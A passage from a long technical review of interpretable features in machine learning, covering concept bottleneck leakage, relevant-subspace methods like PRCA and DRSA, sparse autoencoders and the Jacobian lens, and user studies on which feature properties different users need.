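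On the birds, this model used only 22 of the 112 attributes, plus 500 unnamed activations, and identified 73.3% of the species correctly. A bottleneck model trained independently on the same 22 attributes identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the answers of both.

However, the explanation covers less of the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage also gives only a partial account when concepts are missing, and shows that the two models rely on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights in g for each species were the same in both models. But hundreds of small weights on unnamed activations can together have more effect than five large ones, and the gain of 26 percentage points came from information outside the 22 concepts. Because g is linear here, an engineer could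 add up the contributions of the named and unnamed activations separately and report both totals, as DictXAI does for its residual atom.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. Their accuracy on the birds stays about the same when engineers remove up to 90% of the concepts. Parisini and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors carry much more information than the concept names state, and they consider these models potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses. With a separate residual channel, an auditor can at least see where the unnamed information enters.

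### How many concepts can people use?

Adding concepts makes a vocabulary more complete but lengthens the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph and then guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

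| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Participants guessed about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8, so the study found no number at which understanding dropped sharply. Concepts helped only slightly more than example images, which took less time. Specialists might do better with concepts from their own field, but the study did not test this.

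The bird models show the conflict between these two demands. All 112 attributes are enough to identify the species, but far more than most participants wanted. A list of 22 attributes is short enough to read, but with so few, the model without a residual channel gets more than half of the species wrong. Listing only the few concepts that contributed most to a prediction shortens the explanation, but a user who wants to check the model's reading of the image may still have to look at the others.

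### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive. Some newer methods use a language model to generate concepts for a task and a vision-language model such as CLIP, which compares images with text, to score them. An engineer can then build a bottleneck model without concept labels.

These methods reduce the work of labelling but do not prevent leakage. According to Parisini and colleagues, they behave like sequential bottleneck models, the kind that reached 69% in the test with no fours or fives. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "curved beak" may be high because the bird looks like a hawk, even if its beak is hidden. The final classifier can use that resemblance, and a reader would wrongly attribute its prediction to the beak.

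Longer lists of concepts have not closed the gap in accuracy either. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that these models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in the published evaluations, which suggests that their lists are also incomplete. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a vision-language model that recognises them, so it may not work for specialised medical images.

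Without concept labels, an engineer cannot compute the leakage score or check whether "curved beak" is right for a given photograph. Parisini and colleagues suggest testing these methods on datasets that have labels. For a new task, a specialist could label a few hundred images for testing, which would cost much less than labelling the whole training set.

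## Can explanation features be found inside the model?

Explaining a model with named concepts requires a person or a language model to propose the concepts, and the proposed set may leave out what the network uses. An analyst can instead look for features in the network's activations. This search needs no concept labels, but the analyst then has to work out what the features mean.

### Relevance instead of variance

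Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. These can be the wrong directions for an explanation, because a network's output may not depend on its most variable activations. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which looks for the directions that contribute most to the output.

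Let a be the activations for one input, and let c describe how strongly the output responds to each of them. With LRP, cᵢ is the relevance of activation i divided by aᵢ. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the relevance that passes through their subspace is

R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc).

PRCA chooses the U that maximises the average of R over many inputs. The solution consists of the eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ that have the largest eigenvalues. If c equalled a, this would be PCA without subtracting the mean.

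Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is +10 for half the inputs and −10 for the other half, and the second is always 1. The output equals the second activation, so c = (0, 1). PCA selects the first direction because its variance is 100 and the second's is 0. But the relevance is ±10 × 0 = 0 along the first direction and 1 × 1 = 1 along the second, which is the whole output, so PRCA selects the second.

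The result is this clean only because the positive and negative values cancel. If the first activation were +10 for every input, PRCA would select a mixed direction, about (0.67, 0.74). The relevance along it would be (6.7 + 0.74) × 0.74 ≈ 5.5, more than five times the output, and the relevance along the perpendicular direction would be about −4.5. An analyst who showed only the top component would credit an activation that doesn't affect the output, so analysts should also report the relevance of the remainder.

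Chormai's team tested PRCA on image classifiers. For each class they kept a single direction in one layer and computed a heatmap of the relevance passing through it. They then removed patches from the image, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the class score. A lower number in the table means the score fell sooner.

| What the heatmap includes | VGG16, objects | NFNet-F0, objects | ResNet18, scenes |
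|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA clearly beat PCA on the first two networks. On ResNet18, the gap of 0.09 is well within the error margin of up to 0.42. On VGG16, a single PRCA direction did better than the full activations. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full activations contain negative contributions that hide mildly relevant areas, and that the projection reduces these contributions. The heatmap then shows supporting evidence more clearly but omits some of the evidence against the class, such as the −4.5 in the example.

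### Several subspaces for one prediction

A heatmap for "basketball" may highlight the players, the ball and the court without distinguishing between them. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), from the same paper, divides the whole activation space into K perpendicular subspaces, each of which may have many dimensions. In the paper's example with four subspaces, separate heatmaps highlight the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball, and they add up to the ordinary heatmap.

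DRSA finds the subspaces by scoring each possible division using only positive relevance. For each subspace, it takes the quadratic mean of the relevance over the inputs, which is high if the subspace is very relevant to some of them. It then combines these values across subspaces with a mean that uses square roots, which is low if one subspace has nearly all the relevance.

For example, suppose that two images have a relevance of 4 each, to be divided between two subspaces.

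| Division | First subspace | Second subspace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subspace handles one image | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.8 |
| Both share every image equally | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| One subspace handles everything | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

DRSA gives the first division a higher score. It starts from random subspaces and improves them step by step, so it may miss the best division. A high score also does not guarantee that a person will recognise what a subspace stands for.

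In a version of the patch test that removes the top patches from all four heatmaps together, DRSA scored 2.81 on VGG16. A variant that ignores how the output responds to the activations scored 3.20, and random subspaces scored 4.07. Random subspaces therefore achieved 60% of DRSA's improvement over the undivided heatmap, which scored 5.97. Taking patches from several heatmaps apparently helps even if the subspaces are meaningless. On NFNet-F0, DRSA and the variant both scored 1.96.

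A practical test used a known fault in VGG16, which tends to label images with a certain watermark of Chinese characters as "carton". One of the four DRSA subspaces for "carton" responded to the watermark. Relevance in that subspace distinguished watermarked images from the rest with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.909. The best cluster of ordinary heatmaps reached 0.842.

Chormai's team then added watermarks to a quarter of the images of similar objects, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points but required someone to prepare those images. DRSA only required someone to recognise the watermark in the heatmaps. But the researchers already knew about the watermark, so the test doesn't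 show how often an engineer would notice an unfamiliar fault.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

DRSA produces a few broad subspaces, whereas a language model may use thousands of specific features. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things.

According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two neurons represent three topics, with chemistry along (1, 0), weekdays along (0, 1) and rugby along (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both chemistry and rugby. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean rugby, or chemistry and weekdays together, each at strength 0.7. If few topics occur at a time, rugby is the better guess.

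A sparse autoencoder makes this guess automatically. Its encoder converts the activations a into a long list of feature values z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

z = σ(Wₑa + bₑ), â = W_d z + b_d.

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λS(z),

where S penalises descriptions that use many features, for example by adding up the values in z. Some newer designs simply keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero.

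DictXAI's sparse coding serves the same purpose. It searches for the best weights for each input, while an autoencoder's encoder computes them in one step. Schnake and colleagues point out that a fixed encoder limits which descriptions the method can find and may fail on unusual inputs.

The features have no names at first. To label one, researchers collect texts on which its value is high and look for what they have in common, either themselves or with a language model. These labels can be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

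### What the reconstruction leaves out

The rebuilt activations â differ from the real ones, which can affect the model's output. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained eight autoencoders with different dictionary sizes on the same layer. In the last column, 100% would mean that the model's prediction loss was as low with the rebuilt activations as with the real ones, and 0% would mean that it was no lower than with the layer's average activations.

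| Features in the dictionary | Active at a time, on average | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Larger dictionaries work better, but the last doubling in size, from 49,152 to 98,304 features, added only 0.3 percentage points. The 97% also looks better than it is, because it is measured against a model with one layer frozen at its average, which performs very badly. If freezing the layer raised the loss from 3 to 10, recovering 97% of that increase would still leave the loss at 3.21.

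DictXAI attributes an output to its atoms by subtracting them one at a time. An analyst can do the same with the features, subtracting them from the activations instead. The error a − â corresponds to DictXAI's residual atom, and the explanation should also report the error's share of the output.

### Are the features natural units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true features. Leask's team call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken into smaller ones).

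One way to test whether an autoencoder's features are complete is to add features from a larger autoencoder. If the squared error falls, the added feature contains information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the feature mostly repeats something already there. In one comparison, 657 of the larger autoencoder's 1,536 features had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When this phrase occurred, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, twice the increase for the larger one.

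Researchers tested whether features can be broken down further by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

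The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for "Einstein". The result shows that an autoencoder can present something with recognisable components as a single feature, but not that GPT-2 itself assembles Einstein from these parts.

The training penalty makes combined features more likely. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), and the model represents a blue square as (1, 1). Describing this with two separate features takes values of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A single "blue square" feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71), takes a value of only 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the combined feature incurs a smaller penalty. A small dictionary has no room for every combination of colour and shape, so enlarging it creates combined features as well as adding missing information. Leask and colleagues conclude that analysts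 should choose the dictionary size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

It also seems doubtful that a model has only one set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two analysts could therefore give different lists of features for the same model and prediction.

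The criticism has continued. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy, the faults that autoencoders were supposed to remove. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines. Such comparisons are needed because a sensible label does not prove that the model learned the feature. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features even from language models with random weights.

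### Looking for a known concept

The features might still be useful even if they are not natural units. Kantamneni's team tested this with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they ran texts through Gemma 2 9B, a language model from 2024, and trained some classifiers on its original activations and others on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

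The researchers simulated an engineer who tries several classifiers and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then tested whether adding autoencoder classifiers to the options would help. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have chosen an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new data would have been slightly worse. Adding them did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data can mislead when labels are wrong or the type of text changes, so for those cases the researchers compared single classifiers directly. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the autoencoder classifiers.

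For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts, but only 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have suggested that the language made no difference.

An earlier study favoured autoencoders, but its comparison may have been too weak. When Kantamneni and colleagues let autoencoder classifiers use every token but restricted ordinary classifiers to the last token, the autoencoder classifiers did better on 19.6% of the tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use every token.

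These tests measure classification, which is only a proxy for explanation. They still suggest that someone who already has labelled examples of a concept should start with a simple classifier on the activations, which is also how one builds a concept activation vector. These papers contain less evidence on changing a model's behaviour, but it also favours simpler methods. In a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, such methods removed knowledge about biological weapons more effectively than fixing the values of selected features did.

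### Looking for an unknown concept

In *Position* (2025), Kenny Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only concepts that are already known. Unlike a classifier, which needs the concept as an input, an autoencoder can produce it as an output. They suggest using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts that bias a model, predict health outcomes or reveal a spurious correlation.

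Kantamneni's experiments include two discoveries of this kind. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. A panel of three language models later judged 25% of 1,000 sampled labels to be wrong.

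In both cases, however, the team could make the same discovery with logistic regression. For the first dataset, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Autoencoders still had the advantages that their features are often already labelled and that they can separate reasons a single classifier would combine.

Wrong labels do more harm in discovery, because nobody yet knows what the right label would be. Features can also appear to separate two groups of texts by chance. If an analyst compares the groups on 131,000 features, and each meaningless feature has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing to separate them, about 131 meaningless features will do so. The analyst should therefore treat each discovery as a hypothesis and test it on new texts.

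### When one direction is not enough

An autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one value. That suits a concept that varies in degree, but the days of the week form a cycle. Engels and colleagues (2024) found such a cycle in GPT-2, in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. As Leask and colleagues describe it, the activations for weekday names formed a circle when rebuilt from a cluster of autoencoder features.

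Representing the days of the week as points on a circle takes two dimensions. Suppose Monday is at an angle θ of 0°, each later day is another 51.4° around, and each day has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone cannot distinguish them. With both coordinates, every day has its own position, and moving two days ahead is a rotation by 103°, including from Saturday to Monday.

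The autoencoder's features still contained the circle, but a list of their separate attributions would not show it. An analyst has to group the features first, as with latitude and longitude. Subspaces like those DRSA finds can have several dimensions, so one could hold the whole circle, although DRSA's score doesn't measure whether a subspace contains one. Finding a circle doesn't prove that the model uses it to calculate. To test this, an analyst could rotate the activations and check whether the model's answers change to the corresponding day.

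### Directions that come with words

The features described so far have to be labelled after they are found. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues instead start from the words in a model's vocabulary and calculate a direction for each.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change in one layer's activations would change the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. The model already has a matrix W that converts final activations into a score for every token. Each row of WJ is therefore a direction in the earlier layer that, on average, makes one token more likely, now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to capture what the model could put into words in general, not just what it is about to output in one text.

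There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can span the whole activation space. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as all positively weighted sums of a few of them, usually at most 25. It isn't a linear subspace, because the sum of two of its points may require more than 25 directions.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". Neither the text nor the answer contains the word "spider", but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activations' coordinates for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

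To check whether other directions would have worked equally well, the researchers represented each unstated step without using the lens, by averaging the activations for several texts that implied it. They split this representation into a part inside the J-space, which held about 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the exchange on 90 questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
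|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60% |
| Part of the representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part had most of the effect, which is another case where variance is a poor guide to what the output depends on. The J-space generally accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

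But a word's appearance in the lens does not prove that the model uses it for the task. In another experiment, "Spanish" appeared whenever the model read a Spanish passage. Exchanging it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The exchange showed that it would have been wrong to list "Spanish" as a reason for the continuation, which the lens alone could not show.

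The J-space covers only part of what a model computes. Suppressing its most active directions hardly changed performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification, but sharply reduced performance on questions with an unstated step.

The lens also has no direction for a concept that needs several tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Exchanging number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them. The main evidence comes from a few Claude models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model but does not test the percentages above.

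### Input patterns or internal features?

Schnake and colleagues give three reasons for defining features in the input, as DictXAI does. First, features inside a network are as opaque as the network, and an autoencoder adds a second model that also needs explaining. Second, patterns in the input can have explicit meanings, such as an angle, a width in milliseconds or the concentration of a substance. Third, the same patterns can be used to explain any model that takes the same inputs, so an analyst can compare how two networks reach their decisions.

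The work on autoencoders supports the first reason, since the list of features depends on the dictionary's size and the labels can be wrong. But DictXAI's explanations also depend on the choice of dictionary and the sparsity rule.

The second reason is strongest for signals such as heart recordings, where experts already measure patterns in the input. It is weaker for learned atoms, because someone has to work out what they mean from pictures, much as with internal features.

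The third reason is a real limitation of internal features, because a direction in one network's activations has no counterpart in another network with different layers. Labels help a little, because an analyst can check whether two language models both have a feature labelled "spider", but features with the same label may affect the two models differently.

The main objection to input patterns is that they cannot express abstractions that the model forms later. The sentence about webs does not contain the word "spider", and adding up patterns from the sentence will not produce it. An explanation in input features can show that "spins" and "webs" contributed to the answer "8", but not that the model first arrived at a spider. Nor can it be used to predict that replacing this intermediate step with an ant would give "6". The same applies to images if a concept such as "outfit" covers many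 arrangements of pixels that share no pattern.

DictXAI cannot yet process raw text because it requires fixed-size inputs. Schnake and colleagues also warn that the number of atoms needed for fine detail can grow exponentially with input size.

No experiment has settled the dispute, since researchers have mostly used the two kinds of feature for different tasks. When Schnake's team removed artificial marks from images of digits, they excluded methods based on internal features, which offer no direct way to delete a mark from the training data. Cleaning the data also protects any network trained on it later. Chormai's team corrected one existing network's "carton" score without retraining the network, but another network would need its own analysis.

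An explanation can also use both input features and internal features. DRSA first attributes the output to its subspaces and then attributes each subspace's share to the pixels. This gives a number for each pair of pixel and subspace, which can show, for example, how much the pixels of a player's shirt contributed to "basketball" through the subspace for outfits. The same two steps could show how much the word "webs" contributed to the output "8" through the internal feature "spider". The method requires an extra backward pass through the network for each internal feature, so it adds little computation for four subspaces but a lot for thousands of autoencoder features.

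## How does the right choice depend on the user and the task?

An engineer who wants to correct a network can work with directions in its activations, but a social worker who has ten minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse needs different features. The main evidence on such differences comes from *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek et al.), which describes five projects with people who knew their own field well but not machine learning. In all five, confusion about features was a major obstacle to using the model.

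| Project | Users | What the model predicts or detects | Features it used | What users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Social workers | Risk that a child will be removed from home | More than 400 hand-designed features | Natural wording and a clear link to risk |
| Online education | Instructors and course designers | How students engage with a course | Grades, hours of video watched, forum posts | Broader concepts such as "participation" |
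| Cybersecurity | Security analysts | Computers under an attacker's control | Summaries of network activity | The original log entries |
| Cardiac surgery | Six clinicians | Complications after surgery | Patient details, and averages and trends of vital signs | The original signals |
| Satellite monitoring | Six satellite experts | Unusual periods in sensor data | Signals with the gaps filled in | A mark on every filled-in value |

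The security analysts were looking for malware that contacts its operator through generated domain names. The attacker and the infected computer generate the same list, the attacker registers one name, and the computer tries the names in turn until one responds. A high count of failed requests is therefore a useful warning sign for a model. But an analyst has to look at the domains themselves to decide whether there is an attack, and the count doesn't include them.

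The clinicians disliked aggregates for a similar reason. Heart rates of 70, 70, 70 and 70 have the same average as 40, 100, 40 and 100, but a doctor would react to them very differently. According to Zewe (2022), in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, the learning scientists preferred aggregates such as "participation" to separate features such as the number of forum posts, though they still wanted to know how the aggregates were calculated.

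More abstract features are therefore not always more interpretable. The task may explain much of the difference, since an instructor can judge a large class from a summary, while a doctor has to notice what is unusual about one patient. The same person may also want both levels of detail. In *VBridge* (2021), which describes the cardiac surgery tool, four clinicians praised a hierarchy of features that let them skip unnecessary detail, but also valued the links from each feature to its context.

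The satellite experts could not tell which parts of a signal the sensor had recorded, because their display showed estimated and measured values in the same way. This problem was unrelated to abstraction.

These accounts come from the people who built the tools. They show that needs vary, but because the projects differed in users, tasks and data all at once, we can't separate the effect of a person's profession from that of the task.

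### Which users need which properties?

Zytek and colleagues distinguish five types of user by their goals. Developers build and test models, and theorists study how models and algorithms work. Ethicists, who may be computer scientists, social scientists or policymakers, examine fairness and accountability. Decision makers use the predictions in their work. Impacted users are the people the decisions affect, such as loan applicants.

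The paper then replaces the single label "interpretable" with a list of properties that a feature may have.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know what the words or codes refer to | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to users | "The child has no siblings", but not "child has siblings: false" |
| Understandable | Users can reason about the quantity | Horsepower, but not normalised horsepower |
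| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower for a car's top speed, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | A formula, usually from experts, combines several original features | "Participation" |
| Trackable | Users can trace it to the raw data | Average heart rate shown with the signal |
| Simulatable | Users can recalculate it themselves | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which might be an average or a trend |
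| Predictive | It correlates with the outcome | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | The model accepts it without an error | A number, for a model that cannot take categories |
| Model-ready | It has the exact format used in training | Normalised horsepower |

Developers and theorists mostly need the last three properties, because they want to know what the model does with its actual inputs. Decision makers usually need some or all of the first four, and the clinicians also needed simulatable features. Ethicists may need either set, depending on their expertise and on whether they are examining the model or its effects. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 laypeople and found that requirements also varied with the goal, such as detecting bias, learning from a system or resolving a disagreement with it.

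People affected by a model's decisions rarely know much about machine learning and often lack expertise in the field where the model is used. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, some participants asked for more information about the individual features in a SHAP explanation. Others thought the explanation could help a customer contest a decision even if she did not fully understand it, because she would know where to ask further questions.

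Users' needs can conflict. One screener in the child welfare project saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a risk score, and could not imagine how that protected a child. The feature is understandable but not meaningful to her. A developer needs to see it, because it may show that the model has learned a quirk of the records. Leaving it out of the explanation would spare the screener some confusion but hide part of the reason for the score.

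Researchers rarely specify which properties they mean. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features or an equivalent phrase, all published since 2015 in 19 leading conferences and journals. Of the 49 that claimed to produce such features, only 18 gave a concrete definition. Across all 106 papers, 30 gave at least a brief definition or a measure. Seven of those 30 counted features as interpretable if people had selected or designed them, or would have selected similar ones. The child welfare features that confused the screeners would count as interpretable under that criterion.

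Only one of the papers measured interpretability directly with users. It asked 35 online workers to calculate features from new data, which tests whether a feature is simulatable but not whether it helps anyone make a decision.

### Do users decide better, or only prefer the explanation?

The child welfare findings come from a study in *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Twelve data or social scientists and 13 child welfare screeners read descriptions of suspected abuse, saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and decided whether each case needed investigation. They could open several screens, including a list of each factor's contribution to the score, a page for changing factors and a page on past cases with the same score.

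The screeners marked the list of contributions as helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses, the page on past cases in 20.5%, and the page for changing factors in 16.4%. The scientists also clearly preferred the list. Participants complained about the number of factors, overlapping features such as a child's exact age and several age bands, and values of "true" and "false". The team responded by showing only ten factors at first, merging the age bands, and rewriting false statements as negative sentences.

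The study compared whole screens, so it doesn't show how much the new wording helped. It also couldn't measure whether decisions improved, because the case descriptions were real but the data behind the scores were synthetic, with no outcomes to check. Participants' trust in the scores is a poor substitute for that check, because the most common reason they gave for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own intuition.

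The *Pyreal* study, by contrast, changed the features and kept the model fixed. Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online and showed them SHAP explanations of predictions about house prices and students' exam results. Each participant saw readable features for one dataset and model-ready features for the other, and rated the usefulness of each explanation from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Readable features | Model-ready features |
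|---|---|---|
| 28 with little data experience | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| 36 with more data experience | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| 30 with experience in real estate (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Readable features helped most in the group the team had designed them for, while people with more data experience gave the model-ready features higher ratings. The paper does not report whether these differences are statistically significant. People who worked in real estate were only slightly more positive about the readable version. Some were confused because each row of the data describes a block of houses, but they were used to thinking about single homes. One participant could not understand how there could be 190 bedrooms. Restoring the original units had made the number readable, but describing houses by the block still did not suit her work.

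In a second study, 20 new participants saw both versions side by side. Those with little data experience chose the readable one in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the others chose it in 61 of 80. The second result seems to contradict the lower ratings from data-experienced people in the main study. But it comes from only eight people, and people can notice differences in a direct comparison that they miss when they rate explanations one at a time.

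Both *Pyreal* studies measured perceived usefulness. Seven participant comments on readable explanations questioned the model's reasoning, compared with one on model-ready explanations, which is a little evidence of better understanding. One person thought income had too much influence on the predicted price. Nobody tested whether such objections were right or led to better decisions.

That test matters because people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them perform better. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which proposes a new unit of attribution for images, asked 43 people to compare explanations of the same prediction. They chose MorphoSHAP as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM, which highlights individual pixels, in 15.2%. But when they had to identify an object from an image masked according to the explanation, they were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7%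 with Grad-CAM. The methods also use different algorithms, so the study does not isolate the effect of the choice of features.

People may also perform differently without feeling more confident. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), 99 participants saw logic-based explanations either in full or with details clustered, removed or both. The level of detail affected their accuracy and answering time but had no significant effect on their confidence. The effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the explanations did not describe a trained model's predictions.

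Better features may not improve a user's decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people each judged eight loan applications. Some had no AI assistance, some saw only the AI's advice, and others also saw one of several kinds of explanation. People given feature-based explanations were no more accurate than those given other forms of AI assistance. The experiment varied the type of explanation, so it did not test whether more readable features would have helped.

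### Does retraining on readable features cost accuracy?

An engineer can provide readable features by training a new model on them, or by keeping the existing model and translating its explanation into them. The new model uses the features in its explanation, but its predictions may be worse than the original model's.

The child welfare team retrained its model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability. Alexandra Zytek told Zewe that the loss of performance was "almost negligible", but the article gives no figures. MIT's course page *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML* compares two models of Californian house prices, one using automatically engineered features and the other using the dataset's original columns. Both explained about 85% of the variation in prices.

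MIT acknowledges that, in theory, restricting the features should reduce performance. It argues that real projects have limited data, so readable features can help a model generalise by keeping out accidental correlations. The housing example is weak evidence for this because software normally computes engineered features from the original columns, so the readable model had no less information than the other one. Making a model readable is more likely to reduce performance when it means dropping a measurement.

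Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues tested this more directly in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). Members of the public rated the features of two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about medical signs of smoking. The rating scale, described in the team's earlier paper *Improving Explanations* (2026), covers both a feature's relation to the outcome and how well people understand the feature and its measurement.

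For each dataset, the researchers trained one random forest on the five most predictive features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most predictive. The table shows the results for smoking. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for smokers and the accuracy for non-smokers.

| Features | Balanced accuracy | Smokers identified | Non-smokers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
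| All 24 | 83.1% | 86.9% | 79.3% |
| Five most predictive | 75.4% | 95.4% | 55.4% |
| Five predictive and understandable | 75.5% | 95.1% | 56.0% |

Choosing more understandable features did not reduce performance, but using only five features reduced it by almost eight percentage points. The five-feature models wrongly classified about 44% of non-smokers, compared with 21% for the full model. The researchers tuned only the five-feature models, so tuning cannot explain why they did worse. For the telephone company, five features were enough, giving a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with 73% for an untuned model with all 19.

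The choice of raters also matters. The understandable set contained age and weight in place of two blood measurements, serum creatinine and the liver enzyme Gtp. A doctor might have rated those two measurements as highly as age, which would have left no reason to replace them.

After exclusions, 59 people rated explanations from both five-feature models from 10 to 50. The understandable versions scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone company and 0.08 higher for smoking, and neither difference was significant. Another 60 people chose between the two versions side by side. They said they understood the understandable version better in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone company and 200 of 300 for smoking, both significantly more than half. As with *Pyreal*, people showed a clearer preference when they compared versions directly than when they rated them separately, but Rossberg and colleagues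 did not test comprehension.

Explanations that use understandable features can still be worded unnaturally. One explanation from the understandable set described a customer with the phrase "Tech Support is no", the kind of wording the child welfare screeners disliked.

Because the two versions came from different models, they also gave different reasons, and participants may have preferred one version for its reasons. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) has the same problem, because the explanations it compares, some using single features and others using features grouped according to the learning sciences, come from four different models.

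### When is a translated explanation exact?

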